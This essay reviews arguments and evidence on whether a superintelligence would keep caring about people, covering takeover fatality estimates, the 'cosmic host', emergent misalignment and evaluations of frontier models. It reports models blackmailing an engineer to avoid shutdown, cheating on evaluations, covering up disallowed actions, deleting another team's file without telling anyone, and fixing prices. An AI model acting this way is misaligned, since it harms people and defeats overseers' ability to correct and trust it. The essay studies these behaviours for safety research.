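In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist debate how care and honesty might fare without retaliation. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, and that he imagines this because it is at least slightly plausible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligence could think of lies for which getting caught was unimaginable, and then nothing would hold it back. If the pessimist is right, the desire for approval produces cooperation only between people of roughly equal power.

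The optimist answers with the kind of pride described earlier, which makes someone want to be honest whether or not anyone is watching. An AI that behaves well only because it is afraid of getting caught is just being cautious, and will wait until it has a really good plan before crushing people. An AI with real pride wouldn't want such a plan, but the two would behave alike for as long as people could catch them.

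The pessimist then returns to the worry that pride needs occasional contact with people who can shame you, since people start to behave badly or strangely when they have no social contact or when nobody can check their power. The optimist suggests finding out why humans need this contact and building an AI that doesn't. Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but arise only in certain setups.

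His conclusion seems right about what is possible, but it is harder to say how likely such motives are, because his main evidence is introspection by someone who has always lived among equals. Like Tomasello, *Niceness is unnatural* explains human caring partly by how hard it is to fake. Caring might still continue when nobody could check it, since people keep many habits that no longer benefit them. But an AI might go on learning long after people lost the ability to check it. If honesty reduced its reward even slightly, further training could gradually remove that honesty, whereas a human adult's character is harder to retrain.

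### What people do with power

The human evidence is mixed. Byrnes's optimist mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. He is a reasonable counterexample to the idea that power always ruins people, but a weaker example of respect for those who couldn't fight back, because his government detained opponents without trial.

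Lee also needed Singaporeans, as every human ruler has needed other people. Even the most brutal dictator has to sleep and needs generals who follow orders. Rulers are therefore a poor guide to how a mind without equals would behave. A ruler may treat his subjects decently because he needs them, or cruelly because he fears them. A superintelligence with no rivals might have neither reason, so it could treat weaker minds better or worse than a ruler would.

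In one economics experiment, a person decides how to divide money with a stranger who can't refuse or retaliate. Many people give some of it away. They tend to give less when even the experimenter can't tell who gave what, but some still give. So being observed explains only part of human generosity. The sums are usually small, though, and the stranger is another human.

Our treatment of animals is a closer comparison. People pay to protect endangered species that will never do anything for them, and they keep billions of chickens in miserable conditions because it makes meat cheaper. Both facts fit the calculation above. Most people care a little about animals, enough to protect them only when harming them would bring little benefit. If a superintelligence cared about people to the same degree, how it treated them would depend largely on how much use it had for the resources they were using.

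### How little it would cost to spare people

People need very little by the standards of a superintelligence. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that the whole species needs 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Some AI enthusiasts conclude that even an indifferent superintelligence would leave us alone, because it could get so much more elsewhere.

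Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that reaches Earth to $77 of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, which is the same fraction of the total. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it, and an AI that cared nothing for people would do slightly better by taking all the sunlight. This is a good reply to the claim that an indifferent AI would spare Earth. But Arnault could spend $77 on something he wanted even slightly, so if the AI cares about people at all, it does matter how little sunlight Earth needs.

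Christiano thinks it quite likely that an AI would be at least a little kind, meaning that it would care about what weak agents that already exist actually want. He argued this with Soares in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on this kind of care. That is far more than a trillionth, which would be about $100 a year out of humanity's income of around $100 trillion. Since humans are the only example we have of a very intelligent mind, Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind.

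Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to historical accidents that an AI wouldn't share. For example, people had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track every debt, and understood others by empathy. Christiano replies that a long list of separate causes makes kindness look less like a fluke, because other minds could have their own lists. AIs, for instance, learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward them for treating people well. A trillionth part of kindness would also take so few resources that competition would hardly select against it.

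Christiano takes one counterargument more seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness when our ancestors were not very intelligent, and had little time to remove it after they became smarter. Developers, however, keep training an AI as it gets smarter, which could remove any kindness it has. Christiano thinks this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training, and he agrees that enough training of that sort would eventually remove it.

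Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts rough numbers on the argument. If AIs took over and expanded their industry as fast as possible, they would probably kill everyone as a side effect, for instance by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive might delay the expansion by less than a month, at a cost of well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually reach. The notes give an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to pay this, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough:

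0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

A small motive to spare people could fail because the AI was too impatient to accept a month's delay. Several AIs could be racing each other, so that none could slow down without falling behind. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the motive, as people and organisations often neglect easy tasks that are very low priorities. The notes also account for deaths during the takeover itself, and for AIs that want to do something terrible to people. Their overall estimate is that about half of the people alive would die after a takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction.

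These are guesses, and one reader thought there was at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. But the reasoning behind them implies that an AI only slightly stronger than its opponents has more reason to kill people than one with overwhelming power, because killing them might decide whether it wins. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that an AI with a strong enough advantage could protect humanity using few resources, even from dangers humanity itself later posed. Overwhelming power would remove a superintelligence's need for people and most of its reasons to fear them. If it cared about them slightly, they might be safer with it than with several evenly matched AIs at war.

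### Caring in the wrong way

Soares thinks there are many ways to care about weaker beings and that most of them wouldn't give people anything they would recognise as a good future. His case doesn't depend on how many resources it would take to respect humans. He also isn't convinced that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop until they understood friendship. He suspects that people with power over young aliens would improve them according to human ideas rather than simply give them what they wanted.

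Christiano replied that decent people who are trying to help someone will notice if that person hates the help, and try something else. Another participant added that anyone worried about ruining the aliens' lives could leave them alone. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep people alive but warp them, which would still be bad, rather than kill them.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives examples of how an AI could care about people and still treat them badly. An AI that cared about people getting what they want might grant every wish within a fixed energy budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. Another might enforce the values of the 2020s forever. A third might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous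 animals. Even an AI that sincerely wanted to preserve humanity might have other wishes that led it to try to improve us, just as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive.

The page usefully distinguishes an AI that has all of our values but gives them little weight from one that has only some of our values. The first would probably give people a small but pleasant corner of the universe. The second might give its version of people a large share, but they could be miserable there. Slight kindness helps only if the AI is more like the first.

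Most of the examples, however, involve an AI that does too much. Leaving people on Earth with their sunlight and their own institutions takes much less understanding of human values than granting their wishes. The AI would still have to decide who counts as a person and prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. But leaving people alone is easier to get right than creating a wonderful future, so Soares's argument is weaker against that possibility.

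Slight kindness could come with slight cruelty. A reader asked Christiano why an AI that picked up a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of power over others. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences about people that conflict with what people want. He was arguing only against the claim that an AI wouldn't care either way about what happens to them. His argument is therefore a reason to think human survival is more likely, but it doesn't show that people would be glad to have survived.

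It is also unclear whether kindness to existing beings would survive long reflection. One commenter loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Another expected to end up caring no more about existing minds than about better ones that could exist. Christiano doubts that most people would lose nearly all their kindness by thinking about it. Still, an AI that reasoned like the second commenter could replace people with creatures it found more worthy of kindness, believing that this was kind.

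### The cosmic host

Redwood Research's estimate of small motives includes rewards from others. Aliens who cared about humanity, for example, might reward an AI for keeping it alive, so even an AI that didn't care about people could have a reason to spare them. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) develops this idea more generally. A singleton would have no rival on Earth, but it might not be the most powerful being in the cosmos.

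He starts by claiming that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. The universe may be infinite or extremely large, in which case it almost certainly contains civilisations far more advanced than ours. There may be other universes. We may be living in a simulation, which would require someone to run it, and many religions describe a god who would also qualify.

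The host might not control our region directly, because its members could be too far away or could have chosen not to interfere. They could still care what happens here and influence it. A distant civilisation might predict how a superintelligence would behave, then treat the things the superintelligence cares about better or worse accordingly. If the superintelligence knew this, it would have a reason to behave well towards beings it might never meet. It might also meet some of them later, which would give it another reason.

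Bostrom then suggests that the members of the host may have developed shared norms, as countries have developed laws of war. They might have come to similar values as they matured, or they might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. A new superintelligence would have a prudential reason to follow these norms, since breaking them could have consequences. It could also have moral reasons. Someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train should probably leave the window open if everyone else asks them to, even if they are strong enough to keep it shut. The host may also know more about morality than we do. Bostrom concludes that developers should aim for a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", which respects the host's norms and doesn't insist on its own way.

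The repeated game shows why the prudential reason could be powerful. Suppose a superintelligence gets 3 in each round by cooperating with people and 3.2 by fighting them, so no weight on the future is enough to stop it. Now suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone stronger would punish it, at a cost that leaves it with −1,000 a round. The expected conflict payoff becomes

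0.999 × 3.2 + 0.001 × (−1,000) ≈ 2.2

and the weight needed falls to about 0.71. A patient superintelligence would then leave people alone.

But the same calculation would apply to a host that punished anyone who wasted resources on inferior beings. If the superintelligence considered both kinds of host equally likely, the two threats would cancel out. However large the possible punishment, the superintelligence would still need some reason to believe that the host favours restraint towards the weak.

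### Whether cosmic norms would protect people

In 2026, debate about the cosmic host raised doubts about nearly every step of the argument. Even if advanced civilisations exist, they may share no norms. Messages between distant stars take years or millennia, which makes it hard to negotiate or to check that others are keeping an agreement. Some civilisations might hide from the others, lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, or take no interest in anyone else. Predicting a distant mind well enough to cooperate with it may be possible only if it reasons much as you do.

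The civilisations may also be very unequal. A rule that holds only because the strongest party can easily impose it is better described as domination than as a norm. The strongest member of the host would then itself be a mind without equals, which raises the original problem again at a larger scale. Bostrom allows for anything from a fully unified host to one whose members are in conflict, but his argument depends on at least some members agreeing.

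A superintelligence would also have to find out what the norms were. Bostrom expects it to be much better at this than people are. That is plausible if careful reasoning is enough, but reasoning alone may not reveal whether there are aliens nearby or what they want, so it might have to wait for a signal. Better knowledge could also weaken the prudential reason for following the norms, since Bostrom notes that some reasons depend on uncertainty that a more informed civilisation might no longer have. If a superintelligence became convinced that nobody was watching, only moral reasons would remain, and he accepts that those may influence only a mind that already has moral motives.

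The most serious problem for people is that the norms might not favour them. Bostrom's good citizen respects the host's interests, and he says that putting human welfare before everything else may be selfish and unwise. He suggests the host might still prefer an AI with human values, because most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, so an AI that shared their values would be fairly easy to satisfy and bargain with. But he also considers that AIs which escape their makers' intentions might all end up with the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might be pleased to see ours escape too.

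Norms that would suit many kinds of civilisation don't obviously require anyone to preserve humanity. Plausible examples are preventing extreme suffering and giving some weight to every being that can be harmed. Both would rule out torturing people, but they might not stop a superintelligence from painlessly replacing people with happier minds. A norm against irreversible changes might prevent that.

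*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* tests how current language models handle these ideas by having them write guiding principles for a superintelligence that takes the cosmic host into account. "ECL" stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should cooperate partly because its choice is evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. In early work on the project, principles that assumed a 90% chance that a host exists gave much less weight to human welfare than principles that assumed a 10% chance. When models had to apply such principles to invented dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 still strongly favoured people, while Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to steer towards the host's supposed interests. The samples were small, and the models may have been repeating patterns from their training rather than reasoning about the cosmos. But if a superintelligence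 responded the same way, believing in a higher power could make it less inclined to protect people.

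## Whether values learned from people survive as AI surpasses them

A superintelligence that didn't need people might still treat them well if it had kept some care or honesty from earlier in its development. Language models learn a lot about both from human writing, and developers then train them to be more capable. If that training gradually removes these values, decent behaviour from today's models is poor evidence of how their successors will behave.

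No current model is superintelligent, so researchers have to compare weaker models with stronger ones, or the same model before and after further training.

### What each view predicts

| View | Expected pattern as ability grows | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Any goal can go with any level of intelligence | Equally capable models can behave very differently, depending on their training | Conduct that depends on ability, whatever the training |
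| Intelligence leads to moral conduct | Stronger models behave better, even where nobody trained them to | Strong models that understand morality and still behave badly |
| Competition favours power and open options | Models come to value power and freedom of action more | Stronger models that want less power |
| Reward training wears away a human-like character | More reward training makes models less like decent people | Heavily trained models that keep their scruples when this costs them reward |

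The orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, so the first row gives what its defenders usually expect from training. Every comparison is also harder to interpret because developers tend to do the most safety work on their strongest models. A stronger model may behave better just because it has had more of that work.

### More consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer A or B, and the team varied the order. It then looked for scores that would explain each model's choices:

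P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The left side is the chance that the model prefers x to y. Each outcome has an average score μ and a variance σ², and Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the gap between scores into a probability. If x's average score is one point higher than y's and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A model that chose at random would get the same average score for every outcome. No set of scores would fit a model that preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x.

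The scores fitted larger models better. The largest models showed circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, less than 1% of the time. This supports Taylor's claim that more intelligent agents have more consistent preferences. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, even across developers.

The preferences the models shared weren't especially moral, so their agreement offers little support for moral convergence. GPT-4o chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American ones, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models agree because they learned from much of the same text. If so, the models could also share the same mistakes.

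The figure for Japanese and American lives is less solid than it sounds. The team modelled the value of N lives in a country as

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where a measures how much the model cares about the number of lives and b how much it favours that country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their values of b. Suppose d is 0.5. If a is 1, the rate is about 1.6 lives to one, but if a is 0.2, it is about 12 to one. A model that hardly responds to numbers can therefore produce a shocking exchange rate from a slight preference. Ignoring numbers is a moral fault too, but it is a different one from thinking that Americans barely matter.

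Larger models more strongly disliked outcomes in which AI gained power by coercion. Models moderately liked other kinds of AI power, regardless of their size. This counts against a simple drift towards power as models grow. But larger models were more opposed to having their preferences reversed, as Bostrom would expect of an agent that protects its goals.

Choosing A or B has no consequences for the model, so these are only stated preferences. When asked an open question, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance, but the models were still only saying what they would do.

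### A small lesson that changes the whole character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then produced text about harming people and taking over the world, though that training included nothing about either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues explain it through the characters that a model learns from human writing. Someone who slips security flaws into a customer's code is more likely to be malicious than a conscientious programmer is, so training on such code strengthens malicious characters in general. An invented calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.01 that its character is malicious, and that malicious programmers plant flaws half the time and conscientious ones 1% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability is

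(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

and after two it is about 0.96. Real training is messier than this, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat it as pure updating on evidence.

Two findings support their explanation. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, the model didn't become broadly misaligned, presumably because writing bad code on request isn't a sign of malice. Researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that they could turn up or down to strengthen or suppress the bad behaviour. The feature was also active when the model processed quotes from morally questionable characters.

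Later work found that the damage is uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly after the narrow training by looking at its internal activity on those questions beforehand. They also tried different learning schedules, but none clearly reduced the harm elsewhere while teaching the narrow task equally well. Some of the bad character thus seems to depend on what the model was like before the training.

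These results are good evidence that current models have human-like characters. They give less reason to expect those characters to stay kind, since human writing contains many villains and a small amount of training can make a model act like one. Developers could cause this by accident if they rewarded cheating without noticing. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic research from August 2026 found that models that had learned to cheat in training later behaved badly in more serious ways.

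### Teaching a model why

The same tendency to generalise can spread good behaviour. In a fictional scenario, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misaligned choices |
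|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, yet training on them improved what the AI did when it had to act. This training worked as well as the largest set of near-copies of the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the AI made misaligned choices 19% of the time.

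The near-copies also made the test scores misleading, because they improved the scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. The advice did reduce misbehaviour in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and fiction about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But good conduct seems to depend partly on the model playing a character called Claude. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had another name. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what it thought than when asked what Claude thought.

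Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious training method generalises badly and that some less obvious ones do better. Their experiments are careful but used older, mostly smaller models in invented scenarios. Lindsey gives a general judgement without a controlled comparison, but he has seen how stronger models behave in use. Teaching models reasons evidently helps, but so far it hasn't produced a character that holds up in every situation.

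### What models do when cheating would work

Tests in which a model can gain by breaking the rules reveal more about its values than questions about parrots do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

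Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some had considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then done it anyway. A sincere misunderstanding of the rules can't explain those cases, though it may explain others.

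AISI found no clear trend in cheating with ability and concluded that training strongly influences it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, makes a wider comparison of 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without telling anyone.

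| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first two models are roughly tied in general ability, but one cheated about once in 125 runs and the other about once in 24. The two Google models differ far more. This matches the first row of predictions, since ability doesn't determine how a model behaves and training can change its behavior a great deal.

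Neither test gives a lasting ranking of companies. OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in AISI's tests but less in Gray Swan's, which used newer models and different tasks. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but developers can still train on similar ones. Kutasov and colleagues showed that a good score may mean little after such training.

The results count against the view that today's increases in intelligence bring moral conduct, because the models cheated even though they can explain well why cheating is wrong. A defender of moral convergence can reply that it starts only at much higher levels of intelligence, but then current models provide no evidence for the view either.

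### Wrong goals and muddled ones

A model that behaves badly may be pursuing the wrong goal, or it may be too muddled to pursue any. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by giving models the same problem at least 30 times. A model that makes the same mistake every time has a bias, while one that makes a different mistake each time has a high variance:

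error = bias² + variance

The team called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones in their mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were either as consistent as smaller ones or less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

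Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got bigger, they improved faster at identifying the goal than at pursuing it consistently. The researchers conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently.

That conclusion depends on a share, which can rise even while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose two models make the errors below.

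| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Large model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Large model, average of ten attempts | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 23% |

The large model is more "incoherent" than the small one, although it is more consistent in absolute terms. The last row uses the paper's finding that averaging several attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts but doesn't change the bias. A model can't send an email ten times and average the results, but it could plan the email ten times before sending it. A superintelligence that checked its work could therefore remove most of its inconsistency and still keep any wrong goal it had.

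The tasks also had clear right answers, and the team believes their rewards were well specified. The team worries that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting mistakes would become the main kind of error as models improve. Much of the cheating in the other tests may have come from rewarding the wrong thing.

These findings are compatible with the more consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues reported, just as a person can have settled tastes and still make erratic mistakes in a long calculation.

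### Whether reward training wears the character away

Byrnes expects the decency that models learn from people to be diluted as more of their ability comes from reward training. Companies greatly expanded post-training in 2025, so the effect might have begun to show by now. Marks and colleagues say that their account of models as human-like characters didn't seem to predict behaviour any worse by the end of that year. This is an informal impression from people who favour the account, but they also argue that it makes sense because a network that can already play thousands of characters can meet most training goals by adjusting one of them, which is easier than developing a new kind of agent from nothing.

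A language model may not keep the human character it learned from people. Networks that began with no knowledge of people have learned superhuman chess and Go purely from reward, so reward training can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any human character. Much longer training might have the same result in a language model, especially on work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensors.

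One experiment hints that AI models may already have preferences outside the assistant character. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. The model was continuing the user's text, not replying as the assistant, yet it made the coin land on the puzzle 88% of the time and on the poison 1%. Across many versions of the experiment, the same network before post-training usually gave each side about an even chance. This preference is good, but a bad one could spread beyond the character in the same way.

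Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with the values. A harder test would reward a goal that is easier to reach by violating the values, such as making a profit when lying would help. The team doesn't claim that its methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

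When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. This looks like the ruthlessness Byrnes predicts, but many human executives have done the same. A model can become less kind without becoming less human-like, and there is currently better evidence that models become less kind than that they become less human-like.

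It is also becoming harder to see which change is happening. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model could still come across as a decent person while more of its decisions depended on reasoning that nobody can read.

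In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, is pleased with current models but very worried about future ones. If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what an average person would want, he would probably choose Claude.

### Proofs that people hadn't found

Byrnes's prediction rests on the premise that systems built on imitation can't go far beyond what people already know. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Before covering the proof in any detail, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it came through Claude and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This proof and other 2026 results, such as the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, show that systems built on language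 models can find things that generations of experts couldn't.

Imitation may explain more of this than Byrnes allows. A child who learns long multiplication by copying a teacher can multiply numbers nobody has multiplied before. Similarly, a model that learned how mathematicians reason could reach a new theorem by applying the same methods for longer, trying more combinations and discarding those that fail.

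Reward training is the other obvious possible explanation for the proofs. Developers reward reasoning models for correct answers, and mathematics is unusually easy to check. But pre-training also improved rapidly in 2026, as OpenAI's perplexity figures showed, and more computing power allows a longer search for each proof. The evidence is mixed on whether reward training teaches models anything new. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Neither task is similar enough to research mathematics to establish how much reward training contributed to the proofs.

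If most of the ability came from imitation, Byrnes's premise is wrong, at least for mathematics, and a very capable system could keep much of the character it learned from people. If most of it came from reward training, the premise still stands, but his next claim, that such an agent would be ruthless by default, looks weaker, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have had a great deal of reward training and cheat in fewer than one run in twenty on Gray Swan's tasks.

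Byrnes could reasonably reply that training on proofs gives a model little reason to become dishonest, and that training on business or politics might be much worse. He could also say that people posed the Riemann hypothesis and had studied it for more than 160 years. His sealed box requires whole new sciences, each built on the last, with nobody outside to pose the questions.

Researchers could try a small version of the box by letting models develop a new branch of mathematics over many rounds, with each generation learning only from the previous one's work. After every round, they could test the models' honesty on tasks where lying would help them. If Byrnes is right about dilution, honesty should decline as the models' own discoveries replace what they learned from people. Comparing these models with a second group, working on problems where a persuasive false answer could be rewarded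 as much as a true one, would show how much of the decline came from the reward.
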